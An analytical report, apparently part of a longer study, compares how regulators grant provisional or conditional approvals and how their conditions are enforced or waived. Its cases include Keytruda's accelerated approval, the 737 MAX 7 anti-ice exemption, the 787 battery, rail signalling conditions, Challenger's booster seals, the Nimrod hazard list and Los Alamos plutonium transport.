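Keytruda, Merck's brand of pembrolizumab, helps the immune system attack tumours. FDA gave it accelerated approval for a common type of lung cancer in October 2015, after tumours shrank in a substantial share of patients. The confirmatory trial, KEYNOTE-010, enrolled 1,034 patients whose cancer had returned or grown after earlier treatment. It randomly assigned them to one of two doses of Keytruda or to docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 10.4 months on the lower dose and 8.5 months on docetaxel. FDA converted the accelerated approval to regular approval a year after granting it.

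Kaltenboeck and colleagues report Merck's estimate that the pathway made Keytruda available about three years sooner than ordinary approval would have. Merck has an interest in that number, but even a one-year delay would have meant that patients with months to live never got the drug.

Naci and colleagues tried to measure the gain across 90 cancer uses that FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020. They estimated how many Medicare patients received each drug before FDA converted or withdrew its approval, and used trial results to model how much longer those patients lived than they would have on the older treatment. About 179,000 people got early access and together gained about 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months each on average.

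The gain was distributed very unevenly. Three approvals, one of them Keytruda for lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of it. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use in which it had been shown to extend life, and 17 per cent received one for a use that FDA or the company later withdrew. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

The estimate could be too high or too low. When a prescription could have been for more than one use, the researchers assigned it to the use with a survival benefit, which raises the total. Their model also records only whether patients are alive or dead, so it leaves out both side effects and any relief that a drug gave without lengthening life. Still, the gain is large enough to weigh against abolishing early approval of cancer drugs. If FDA had waited for proof in every case, it would have avoided some useless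 treatments but delayed the few drugs that did most of the good. It would be better to shorten the time that a drug stays on sale after its evidence is overdue or has come back negative.

### Approvals that expire unless the company renews them

A US accelerated approval has no end date, whereas European and Japanese law put a time limit on the approval itself. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* describes the US approval as comparable to a conditional approval, except that the drug formally counts as fully approved from the start.

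The European Union's version is the conditional marketing authorisation, which lasts one year. The company must apply to renew it every year. The authorisation lists "specific obligations", such as finishing a trial by a given date, and the company reports on them in each renewal application. The European Medicines Agency assesses the application, and the European Commission decides whether to renew. Once the company has met all the obligations, it can receive a standard authorisation.

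Since 2014, Japan has offered time-limited approval for regenerative products, such as sheets of living cells that surgeons place on a damaged heart. Regulators can grant it when early studies suggest that a product is safe and probably works. The approval lasts up to seven years, and the company must collect more evidence and apply again before it expires.

| | United States | European Union | Japan, regenerative products |
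|---|---|---|---|
| How long the approval lasts | No fixed end | One year, renewable | Up to seven years |
| What the company owes | A confirmatory trial | Specific obligations and a yearly application | Further evidence and a new application |
| If nobody does anything | The drug stays on sale | The authorisation lapses | The approval lapses |

The last row shows how an expiry date moves the burden from FDA to the company. A failed confirmatory trial was enough for FDA to act against Makena without proving that the drug was useless. But FDA still had to open a proceeding and complete it, and for 30 months every delay kept Makena on sale. If approval expires, the company loses its sales by stalling. Suppose FDA had approved Makena only until 2016, when the second trial was due. The company would have had to ask for more time, explain why enrolment was slow, and ask again each time the extension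 ran out. By 2019 it would have had to defend a renewal despite a negative trial.

Expiry in Europe is less automatic than the table suggests, because an authorisation stays valid while the Commission considers a renewal application that the company filed on time. The agency's experts first advised against renewing Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in September 2023, and the Commission did not make its final refusal until March 2025. That was quicker than for Makena, but it still took 18 months. A long term also makes an expiry date less effective. Seven years is about twice as long as recent US withdrawals of cancer drugs took in Liu's study. And an expiry date adds only paperwork if the approver always grants extensions, as DOE's tank-waste office at Hanford did with its construction deadlines.

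The serious drawback of expiry is that it can take away a drug that works because its trial ran late. Of the 39 cancer uses in Liu's study that had results, 20 showed a benefit. If overdue drugs were like those 39, strict expiry would remove about as many helpful treatments as unhelpful ones. The share of overdue drugs that help is probably somewhat smaller, but not zero, since the 2025 study of completion times found that drugs with larger benefits tended to complete their trials sooner.

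An approver can limit this drawback by setting the expiry date a few months after the trial's agreed completion date and granting an extension only if the company has met its enrolment targets. This would let a company with a slow but honest trial keep its approval without extending the approval of one that had barely begun to enrol patients. If the approval lapses, patients who are already doing well on the drug could continue to receive it.

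## Operating limits and temporary permission in aviation, rail and offshore work

An expiry date limits how long a gap in the evidence can last. Aviation regulators often also limit what people may do with the aircraft in the meantime.

A limit on use reduces what the evidence has to show. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its aeroplane can land in crosswinds of up to 30 knots, but its test pilots have only tried 20. If the regulator bans landings in crosswinds above 20 knots, the existing tests cover every permitted crosswind, and the missing tests matter only if someone breaks the limit. Pilots can obey this limit because the control tower tells them the wind speed. A limit is much less useful when people cannot easily tell that they have crossed it. A limit also does nothing about unrelated hazards, so a crosswind limit would not help if the designers had overlooked lightning.

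### Provisional certificates for unfinished aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. It can issue a provisional certificate while the manufacturer is still working towards the full one. CustomsMobile's *Title 14* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulations, contains the relevant rules in Subpart C of Part 21.

A Class I certificate requires a prototype to have flown for at least 50 hours. Class II, which is for transport-category aircraft such as airliners, requires 100 hours. For Class II, the official flight test programme must also be in progress, and a US manufacturer must already hold a full certificate for another aircraft in the same category. According to eCFR's *Duration* (2026), Class I certificates last 24 months and Class II 12 months.

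The permitted gap is fairly narrow. The manufacturer must certify that it has designed and built the aircraft to the full airworthiness requirements, and that the aircraft "substantially" meets the flight-handling requirements. It must also report that pilots have flown every manoeuvre needed to show compliance. If it has not yet established a limit that a full certificate needs, such as a maximum weight or speed, it must set an operating restriction instead. The FAA must then find that nothing about the aircraft would make it unsafe within its restrictions.

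Most of the assurance for that finding has to come from the design analysis and the test manoeuvres, because the flying hours alone would not justify it. Fifty hours without an accident gives an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the chance of an accident in each hour, by the calculation used earlier for medical device trials.

The FAA also keeps the public off these aircraft. Under eCFR's *Provisionally certificated civil aircraft* (2026), nobody may use one for air transport without special authorisation. Permitted flights include those for certification, crew training, demonstrations to buyers and service testing. Everyone aboard must have a proper interest in the flight or specific permission to be on it, and the operator must tell them that the aircraft has only a provisional certificate. eCFR's *Eligibility* allows an airline to hold a provisional airworthiness certificate for an individual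 aircraft, but CustomsMobile's *Provisionally certificated airplanes* (2026) requires it to log every flight.

If the manufacturer or the FAA decides that the aircraft needs a change to be safe, everyone must stop flying it until the manufacturer has made the change and the FAA has approved it. This rule is stronger than the FDA's clinical hold on device trials because the ban takes effect once either party decides the change is needed, whereas the FDA has to choose to impose a hold.

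### The European permit to fly

In the European Union, an aircraft that has no valid certificate of airworthiness, or cannot currently meet the certificate's terms, may still fly under a permit to fly. Typical uses are test flights, delivery flights and moving a damaged aircraft to a repair base.

The applicant first proposes flight conditions, which describe the exact state of the aircraft and set restrictions on matters such as its route, crew, speed and who may be on board. The applicant must explain why the aircraft can fly safely within them. If the conditions concern the safety of the design, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency or a design company it has authorised approves them. A national authority or an approved organisation then issues the permit, usually for no more than 12 months.

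An airliner might have landing gear that will not retract. Its engineers could calculate that the gear is strong enough to stay down in flight below a certain speed, and propose flying to the repair base below that speed, in good weather, with only the pilots on board. Their safety argument has to cover only that one flight, so they do not have to show that the aircraft could carry passengers all year with its gear down.

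A US provisional type certificate covers a design awaiting full approval, whereas a permit to fly can cover a single aircraft with a particular fault. The permit's narrow purpose makes it easier to justify. Its weakness is that an authorised company can approve flight conditions for its own product, though generally not for the first flight of a new type. Regulators will not see every safety argument before takeoff, so they have to supervise the company's engineers.

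### The 737 MAX 7's engine anti-ice system

A time-limited exemption can go much further than either of these permissions. It suspends a safety rule until a set date, and the aircraft may carry ordinary passengers in the meantime. Boeing requested one for the 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of its newest 737. Flottau writes in *Boeing Pulls 737-7 Exemption Request, Further Delaying Certification* that the exemption would have let the FAA certify the aircraft with "a known noncompliance".

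The problem was in the engine anti-ice system, which heats the inlet at the front of the pod around each engine to prevent ice from building up. Flight testing and analysis had shown that using the system for more than five minutes in dry air could heat the inlet's inner wall beyond its design limit at certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine speed. The FAA received a report of the defect in June 2023.

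In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), the FAA warned that the inlet could break off and damage the fuselage, a window, the wing or the tail, and that the pilots could lose control. The extra drag might also leave the aircraft without enough fuel to reach an airport. No inlet had failed in service, but the FAA thought the risk serious enough to act without first asking for public comments.

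The directive applied to the MAX jets that were already flying, and gave airlines 15 days to make two changes:

- Pilots must not use engine anti-ice in flight unless they are in icing conditions or expect to be.
- Airlines must not send out an aircraft with an anti-ice valve locked open, which their existing rules had allowed. FAA needed more analysis to know whether flying in that state would cause the inlet to fail.

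Changing the documents cost an estimated $85 per aircraft, or $34,170 for all 402 on the US register. The FAA called the directive an interim action because Boeing was developing a modification. It set no date for the modification and said only that it might consider further rules once the modification was available.

FAA could not simply apply the same limit to the MAX 7, because an uncertified aircraft has to meet the design rules first. Boeing therefore asked for an exemption until 31 May 2026 while it developed and certified a redesign. FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023), issued on 28 November, lists the rules involved. Until the redesign was ready, MAX 7 pilots would have followed the same instruction as MAX 8 and MAX 9 pilots.

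Boeing had made such a request before. FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2023), issued that April, records a request for relief until 1 March 2027 for the electronics that control the MAX 7's flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. The rules involved include those on lightning and radio interference, so this is probably the lightning and radiation exemption that FAA had granted, according to Airlinerwatch's *Boeing seeks FAA exemptions for 737 Max* (2023).

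### Was one forgotten switch enough?

The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules* reports two main reasons why Boeing argued that an inlet breakup was "extremely improbable". MAX jets had flown more than 6.5 million hours without a reported case of parts coming off because of overheating, and Boeing said a breakup would require several independent failures under particular conditions.

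The flying record is better evidence than it may look, because nearly all of those hours came before the FAA told pilots to limit their use of the system. But the record alone cannot show that an event is "extremely improbable", which aviation engineers usually take to mean about one event in a billion flight hours. With no events in 6.5 million hours, the upper bound on the rate is about one in 2.2 million hours, roughly 460 times higher than that standard. The record also counts only parts that came off, and Boeing was still inspecting the fleet for inlets with less obvious damage.

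Boeing's claim therefore depended on its second reason. Two retired FAA safety engineers, Joe Jacobsen and Mike Dostert, did not accept it. Both advised the Foundation for Aviation Safety, a group founded by the former Boeing manager Ed Pierson. They said pilots could make the mistake just by leaving the system on, and no cockpit alert would tell them to turn it off. Dostert added that this could damage both engines at once.

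An example with invented numbers shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose that pilots forget to turn the system off on one flight in 1,000, that the air conditions are dangerous on one in 100 of those flights, and that the inlet then breaks one time in 100. That gives one breakup in 10 million flights. If each flight lasts about an hour, this is 100 times more frequent than one in a billion flight hours. To reach Boeing's conclusion, somebody has to show that dangerous conditions are rarer or the inlet is stronger than this example assumes. Pilots are unlikely to forget rarely enough to close the gap, since Dennis Tajer of the Allied Pilots Association said it was "not uncommon" for pilots of other aircraft to leave anti-ice on by accident.

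The instruction could also create a hazard. John Cox, a pilot and safety consultant, pointed out that an aircraft flying along the tops of clouds may repeatedly enter and leave icing conditions. A distracted crew might leave the heat off and let ice build up on the inlet, and the engine could draw in that ice when they turned the heat back on. An approver that restricts the use of a safety system should also check what happens if people use it too little.

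### Why FAA could accept the risk on one aircraft and not the other

Boeing also argued that the MAX 7 would be no less safe than the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which already carried passengers under the same limit. Cox accepted the limit for those jets because he saw grounding the fleet as the only alternative and did not think the risk justified it. He wanted a new aircraft to be repaired before it was approved.

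Refusing the exemption would not necessarily have protected passengers from the defect. An airline waiting for the MAX 7 might have flown MAX 8s, which have the same inlets. Passengers would have been safer in this respect if the airline had kept flying older 737s, whose metal inlets do not have the defect. Boeing's comparison with the MAX 8 was fair but incomplete, because it left out the older aircraft that the MAX 7 might replace.

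The better argument for refusal is that an exemption would reduce Boeing's incentive to fix the problem, as Duckworth (2024), the chair of the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, wrote to the FAA. Boeing could not sell a MAX 7 for passenger service until the FAA certified it, so withholding the certificate gave the company a strong commercial reason to finish the repair. Duckworth also called the defect "a single point of failure subject to human error".

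On 5 January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The accident had nothing to do with the anti-ice system, but unions and politicians increasingly opposed the exemption afterward. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing withdrew its request on 29 January. The company said it remained confident in the exemption but would instead complete an engineering solution during certification. The FAA therefore never ruled on the request.

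The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. FAA (2026) said it had required a redesigned anti-ice system that prevents the inlet from overheating. The agency approved the larger MAX 10 on 20 October, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

The repair took longer than Boeing had expected when it asked for the exemption. The exemption would have ended on 31 May, but Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), published in July, still listed final certification of the anti-ice solution among the remaining work. If FAA had granted the exemption and the redesign had taken the same time, Boeing would have needed an extension or airlines would have had to park their MAX 7s. The work might have gone faster or slower under an exemption, so this case does not prove that refusing one speeds up a repair. It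 suggests that an approver should decide what will happen on the expiry date before granting an exemption, when no airline yet depends on the aircraft.

Delays to repairs are common enough to plan for. In 2018, a broken fan blade on an older 737 destroyed part of the engine's casing, and debris killed a passenger. Almost six years later, the FAA proposed to give Boeing until mid-2028 to develop a stronger casing. Aviation Week's *FAA Extends Deadline For Pratt-Powered 777 Mods* reports that the FAA has also extended the deadline for upgrading the engine pods of some 777s to 2033, and given Boeing until 2029 to finalise the modifications.

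Meanwhile, the MAX jets already in service could fly for years under an interim limit with no end date. Boeing kept delivering new MAX jets while it worked on the redesign, and had delivered more than 2,300 by the end of June 2026 (Boeing, 2026). The limit was a reasonable alternative to grounding the 2023 fleet, but it came to cover more aircraft. The FAA could have kept that number from growing indefinitely, without grounding any aircraft, by setting a date after which new deliveries needed the repair.

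FlightGlobal's *FAA takes action to address 737 Max cabin overheating concern* (2026) reports that the FAA gave airlines 30 days to add emergency procedures for pilots to handle an electrical fault that could make a MAX's cabin dangerously hot. Boeing said it would have an engineering fix ready for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 before those models were certified.

### Special conditions and the 787 battery

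In aviation, the FAA writes a "special condition" when an aircraft has a new or unusual feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover. It adds a design requirement intended to make the feature as safe as the ordinary rules would, and the manufacturer must show that it has met the requirement before it gets its certificate. A special condition is easy to confuse with a condition of approval or an exemption, but it does not excuse missing evidence or, as an exemption would, let the manufacturer put off meeting a rule.

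In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the Boeing 787's large lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire if they overheat. Among other things, the design had to prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. This requirement described the danger well, because one overheating cell can heat its neighbours until they fail too.

Boeing assessed what would happen if a battery cell developed an internal short circuit. In one test, engineers drove a nail into a cell to cause one. The cell released smoke but did not catch fire, and the neighbouring cells did not fail. Boeing concluded that an internal short circuit would stay within one cell, and estimated that a battery would release smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The FAA accepted that the design met the special conditions and certified the aircraft in 2011.

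In January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing in Japan. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. If Boeing's estimate of the battery failure rate had been right, the chance of two or more such failures in that time would have been about one in 20,000. The FAA grounded the US fleet, and other regulators grounded the 787s in their countries.

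The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire and found that an internal short circuit had spread from one cell to the rest. It criticised Boeing for not designing for the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this during certification. The special condition had named the right hazard, but the evidence that Boeing had met the condition was flawed, because one mild result from a nail test did not show how a cell would fail inside a working battery on an aircraft.

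This is a problem with closure, the finding that a condition has been met, and better wording of the condition would not have solved it. A reviewer could have asked for a test that tried to make the failure spread through a complete battery in its normal installation. The redesign that let the 787 fly again in April 2013 relied less on predicting how a cell would behave. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box with a pipe to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The investigators could not establish what had caused the short circuit, so it was sensible to assume another might happen.

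### Conditions that a rail supplier passes to the operator

Railway signalling suppliers often sell the same equipment to many railways and cannot know exactly how each one will use it. EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of electronic signalling systems, deals with this through safety-related application conditions. These are rules the user must follow for the supplier's safety case to remain valid.

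The standard distinguishes between safety cases for a generic product, a generic application (such as a standard design for a junction) and a specific application at a particular place. Anyone who uses a product in a larger system must either meet the conditions in its safety case through their own design or pass them on. The railway's operators and maintenance staff must meet any conditions that remain.

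Railway signalling can detect whether a train is in a section of track by using an axle counter, which counts the wheels entering and leaving. If the counter loses its count after a power failure, the supplier's safety case might require someone to confirm that the section is empty before resetting it to zero. If a signaller resets it while a train is standing there, the system could show the track as clear and let a second train in.

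The signalling manufacturer could meet this condition with equipment that, after a reset, keeps the section marked as occupied until one train has gone through slowly and the counter has registered its wheels entering and leaving. It could instead pass the condition to the railway, which would write a rule telling signallers to have someone look at the track. Either approach might meet the condition on paper, but the second relies on a person following the rule during a power failure, probably while several trains are waiting.

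A supplier often has to pass duties on in this way because it cannot inspect a customer's track. But this creates a bad incentive, since a warning in a manual may cost the supplier almost nothing while a redesign could cost millions. The railway then has to follow the warning for as long as it uses the equipment. The assessor should therefore ask the supplier why it could not remove the condition by changing the design.

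Large numbers of conditions are also hard to manage. If a new line uses ten products and each has 30 conditions, the railway inherits 300. Some will repeat each other, others will be vague, and a few may conflict. DOE struggled to keep track of hundreds of open conditions at its own sites, but it could expect to close them. Many rail conditions have no closing date, so the railway needs to assign each one to a named person, make it a maintenance task or build it into the equipment.

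### Limited acceptance of an offshore safety case

In Australian waters, the operator of an offshore oil or gas platform needs a safety case that the national regulator, NOPSEMA, has accepted. NOPSEMA can accept a safety case for only some stages of a platform's life, or attach limitations and conditions to its acceptance. For example, it might let a company install a platform but not start production, or limit the number of people on board until the company has proved that the lifeboats work.

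NOPSEMA can also restrict a facility after accepting its safety case, as it did with Prelude, Shell's floating plant for producing and liquefying natural gas off Western Australia. In December 2021, a fire in an electrical area led to a loss of power across the facility. NOPSEMA's inspectors concluded that Shell did not understand the risks of the power system well enough. The regulator directed Shell not to restart production until it could show that Prelude would safely recover its essential power after another failure. Shell resumed gas shipments in April 2022.

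NOPSEMA imposed this restriction through a direction after an incident, not as a condition of the original acceptance, but it worked much like one of ONR's hold points. Compliance was easy to check because a plant of that size could hardly restart production unnoticed. The main limitation was that the gap was discovered only after the power had failed with people on board.

### How far each limit depends on people

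Some of these limits need one decision that other people can check, while others need somebody to remember the right action thousands of times.

| Limit | What people must do | What might catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No ordinary passengers on a provisionally certificated aircraft | Check who is on board before each flight | The operator's flight log and inspectors |
| No departure with a MAX anti-ice valve locked open | Check known faults before each flight | Maintenance records |
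| No MAX anti-ice in dry air | Turn the system off whenever icing conditions end | The other pilot, if that pilot notices |
| No axle counter reset until someone has checked the track | Look for a train after each lost count | A slow first train, if the railway requires one |
| No production at Prelude until NOPSEMA is satisfied | Keep the plant shut | The regulator |

How often people have to act matters as much as how reliable they are. If pilots need to turn off the anti-ice system on a million flights and forget once in 1,000, they will forget about 1,000 times. Training that halves the error rate would still leave about 500 errors. Keeping Prelude shut also depends on people, but a restart would require many of them to break the rule together and would give the regulator time to intervene.

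The two parts of the FAA's anti-ice directive differ in how easy they are to follow reliably. An airline's staff can check for a locked valve on the ground and hold the aircraft if they are unsure. Pilots leaving a cloud have other work to do and, on the MAX, may have only five minutes before damage begins. DOE's fire watch has a similar weakness.

An approver that has to rely on a repeated human action can make it safer by asking for an alert, a timer that turns the equipment off, or a second person's confirmation. It can also require tests with ordinary users under realistic workloads, since a procedure that works for a test pilot who expects the problem may fail for a tired crew. Someone should then collect reports of missed steps, including those that caused no damage. For the MAX, that would have meant counting how often pilots left the anti-ice on in dry air, which would have been more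 useful than counting the inlets that had fallen off.

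## Conditions that were waived or left open

Managers and regulators can set a safety condition aside on purpose, record it as met when it isn't, or keep moving its deadline. All of this happened with the space shuttle Challenger, the RAF Nimrod and the trucks that carry plutonium around Los Alamos. The first two cases are well known because people died, and hardly anyone investigates a waiver that did no harm, so those two cases can show how conditions fail but not how often.

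### Challenger's booster seals

Each shuttle launch used two solid rocket boosters. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of a booster's casing (the field joints) and the joint at its nozzle. The secondary ring backed up the primary one, and putty in the joint helped keep hot gas away from both.

On 25 June 1985, engineers inspected a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum that the engineers' model allowed, and had begun to erode the secondary ring. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and Marshall's problem assessment committee imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a constraint remained until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that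 it would not occur on the next flight. The constraint was therefore a condition that had to be met before each launch.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Mulloy waived the constraint for every flight after 10 July 1985. The commission's list of launches includes seven such flights, the last of them Challenger's final flight.

| Flight | Launch date | Nozzle joints afterwards | Field joints afterwards | Joint temperature |
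|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat on a ring | No damage | 81°F |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Erosion | No damage | 76°F |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | No damage | No damage | 79°F |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Erosion | Gas had passed two primary rings | 75°F |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion, and gas had passed a ring | No damage | 76°F |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion, and gas had passed a ring | Erosion | 58°F |
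| 51-L (Challenger) | 28 January 1986 | Lost | Lost | 31°F |

Marshall had plainly not resolved the problem, since five of the first six flights came back with damage or signs of heat at a nozzle joint. Mulloy told the commission that a constraint meant "we have to address the observations" at the review before each flight. In practice, his team checked whether the latest damage was within its previous experience and whether its earlier analysis still held. This test was much weaker than the 1980 definition, because familiar damage could still be likely to happen again.

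Even the weaker test gave good grounds for stopping Challenger. The coldest earlier launch had a joint temperature of 53°F, 22 degrees warmer than Challenger's. Thiokol, which made the boosters, had also measured how quickly an O-ring springs back when the metal around it moves. At 75°F, the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

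Challenger broke apart after hot gas escaped through a field joint on its right booster, and all seven crew members died. Marshall had placed no similar constraint on the problem report for field joints, although one Marshall document described the July constraint as covering all O-ring problems. Repairing only the nozzle joints might therefore have satisfied the constraint without preventing the accident. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had proved wrong for the nozzle joint, the field joint analysis was suspect too.

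The six safe flights before the accident were poor evidence that the waivers were harmless. Six successes are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 39 per cent per flight, by the calculation used earlier for device trials.

### The Nimrod's unfinished hazard list

The Nimrod's open hazards were unfinished items in the safety case, not conditions that a regulator had attached to an approval. Work on them was due before the 2004 handover, when the MOD team responsible for the aircraft was to accept the case. The aerospace company BAE Systems drew up the case with that team. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

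Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. At least one hazard had both labels, so the combined share is less than 70 per cent.

That hazard was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around a duct that carried very hot air. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounted in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that in September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on an exposed hot pipe in the same system. BAE Systems had listed the danger before the accident but had not properly assessed it. Because H73 was unclassified, a manager deciding which open hazards to tackle first could not tell it from a trivial one.

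At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long, and people who believe that have little reason to read a hazard list closely. The flying record was weak evidence about a fire that needed a fuel leak and an exposed pipe in the same place, because an aircraft can fly for decades before the two coincide.

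### Plutonium on the road at Los Alamos

The third case, which involves no disaster, concerns trucks at Los Alamos that carry radioactive material between buildings, sometimes along roads close to the public. The contractor analyzes the safety of these trips in a transportation safety document, which DOE must approve under Part 830.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2023-01* (2024) traces the problems back to 2007, when a federal review team found the document's analysis inadequate. DOE approved the document on the condition that the laboratory estimate the likelihood of a release, with and without safety controls, and the dose at the site boundary. The contractor added the estimates but left them out when it rewrote the safety assessment in a revision that took effect in November 2012. DOE's field office approved this revision and each later one without recognising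 that the old problems had returned.

The older estimates included a scenario in which a waste truck crashed and burned about once in a thousand years. If no safety control worked, a member of the public could receive about 190 rem, far above DOE's guideline of 25 rem. With the larger load that the document allowed from 2012 to 2023, the dose would have been about 217 rem.

The board wrote to the Secretary of Energy about the document in January 2022. In September, DOE agreed with the board's concerns and admitted that its approved method was deficient, but argued that the document was acceptable because it followed that method. The contractor, Triad National Security, introduced temporary measures in March 2023, nearly 15 months after the board's letter. The main measure cut the maximum load from the equivalent of 20 kilograms of plutonium-239 to 8.8 kilograms, which lowered the estimated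 dose to about 96 rem.

DOE's field office approved a revised document on 10 August 2023 with two conditions, both for Triad to meet:

- By the 2023 annual update, resolve comments about one type of package and its markings.
- By the 2024 annual update, resolve further comments, including some on hazard identification and on whether the controls work, and brief the office periodically.

Triad met the first condition within eight weeks. The second was much more important but had a later deadline. DOE's 2016 standard lists an incomplete hazard analysis among the grounds for refusing approval, and the board found that the document did not even mention the cliffs beside one route, although some packages might not survive a 30-foot fall. Refusal would have done little good by itself, because transport could have continued under the previous document, which had a higher load limit. The field office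 had good reason to approve the new limits quickly, but it could have set an earlier deadline for the hazards reviewers already knew about.

In January 2024, the board recommended that the Department of Energy (DOE) rewrite its method for analysing transport, review other sites, investigate its own oversight, and keep the temporary measures until Triad had replaced the document. In *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2023-1* (2024), the Secretary accepted every part.

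The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan to Address Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2023-1* (2024) allows six months for the review of other sites, another 24 for the new method, and up to 24 more for the revised Los Alamos document. If each step takes its full time, the document will be ready around April 2029, more than seven years after the board's first letter. Connery (2024), then the board's chair, broadly accepted the plan but objected that it would probably miss the failures in DOE's own oversight, because DOE intended to correct only problems that the site reviews found.

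The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Ensuring DOE can Safely Transport Nuclear Materials Within its Site Boundaries*, updated in March 2026, reports that DOE has reviewed the other sites and identified improvements to its directives. Identifying improvements is well short of issuing a new method. The summary also gives traffic restrictions as an example of the temporary measures, although the board's recommendation had noted that those restrictions were already in place. Neither DOE's plan nor this summary records whether Triad met the second condition.

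### The person who needs the launch should not hold the waiver

Mulloy helped impose the constraint, decided whether to waive it, and was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. Each delay would have counted against his own project, while the crew bore the risk of flying.

NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the managers who ran the whole shuttle programme. The commission found that those managers apparently did not know about this one, which would have left them unable to object when Mulloy waived it.

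Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the launch decision, saw less wrongdoing in the waivers than the commission did. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says she examined three controversial decisions that she had thought were rule violations and found that they complied with NASA's rules. She gives the formal waiver process as an example. If she is right, replacing Mulloy with a more obedient manager would have changed little. NASA needed a different rule about who could grant a waiver, as well as better reporting.

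The usual safeguard is to give that decision to someone outside the project. Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator for military flying, in April 2010 after Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry. MAA (2014) recorded that the government had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, but this does not show that flying became safer. The 737 MAX 7 is somewhat better evidence, because Boeing could not grant its own exemption and ended up repairing the anti-ice system before approval. Opposition from unions and politicians may also have contributed to that outcome.

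An outside approver can also grant waivers too easily. Sending each repeat waiver to a more senior official than the last would be a sensible addition. Under that rule, the third or fourth waiver of the booster constraint would have reached NASA headquarters well before January 1986.

### Checking the work before closing the item

QinetiQ, the Nimrod's independent adviser, got the same misleading impression as the customer. An independent adviser is not much help if it relies on a presentation by the company that did the work. Counting the entries still marked "Open" would have been a better check and would have taken no more than an afternoon.

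Closure also went wrong in the Challenger records. At a hearing of the Presidential Commission, investigators described a problem report that showed the constraint as closed on 18 December 1985, about six weeks before the accident. Earlier that month, Thiokol had suggested closing it. One of Thiokol's managers said Marshall had asked for the suggestion, while Mulloy and a colleague said they had rejected the suggestion and the report was wrong. Either way, anyone who consulted the report in January would have thought the problem had been resolved.

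A simple safeguard is to have the reviewer responsible for each condition sign it off, as DOE's tank farms office at Hanford did. The person who understands the concern is the least likely to accept an answer to a different question. Hanford's quick closures show that the procedure is practical, but not that it catches bad work. To do that, the reviewer needs evidence that could reveal a failure. The 787's battery passed its special conditions partly because of one mild nail test, and another reviewer looking at the same test might have approved it too.

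### Deadlines that move and corrections that disappear

A deadline tied to the next revision is easy to set and easy to extend, since there will always be another revision, and the activity continues in the meantime. This is how DOE sites could accumulate the hundreds of open conditions that the board counted in 2005. American drug companies have similar freedom when a confirmatory trial runs late.

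The best-supported remedy is to make something the operator wants depend on closing the open issues. ONR withheld final acceptance of the UK EPR and the AP1000 until the vendors had closed every issue, which they eventually did. ONR could wait because nobody was running those reactors in Britain yet, whereas the trucks at Los Alamos are already on the road. DOE could instead have lowered the load limit again on a fixed date unless Triad had dealt with the hazard comments, which would have made each month of delay inconvenient for the laboratory.

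The contractor did meet the 2007 condition, but undid the work five years later. DOE has tried to prevent a repeat by putting the temporary transport measures into the technical safety requirements, which Triad cannot change without DOE's approval. This is an improvement, but DOE had also approved the 2012 revision that undid the earlier work. DOE acknowledged that its reviewers "can change and even reduce commitments from previous approvals", and promised to keep these measures until the new analysis replaces them.

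A permanent list of past conditions and the reasons for them would be a more durable safeguard if reviewers checked every new revision against it. DOE's 2016 standard requires only the next update to explain how the contractor satisfied a closed condition. That requirement would have covered the first revision after the 2007 condition but not the 2012 rewrite, when new reviewers may never have heard of the condition.

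### Open items that undermine each other

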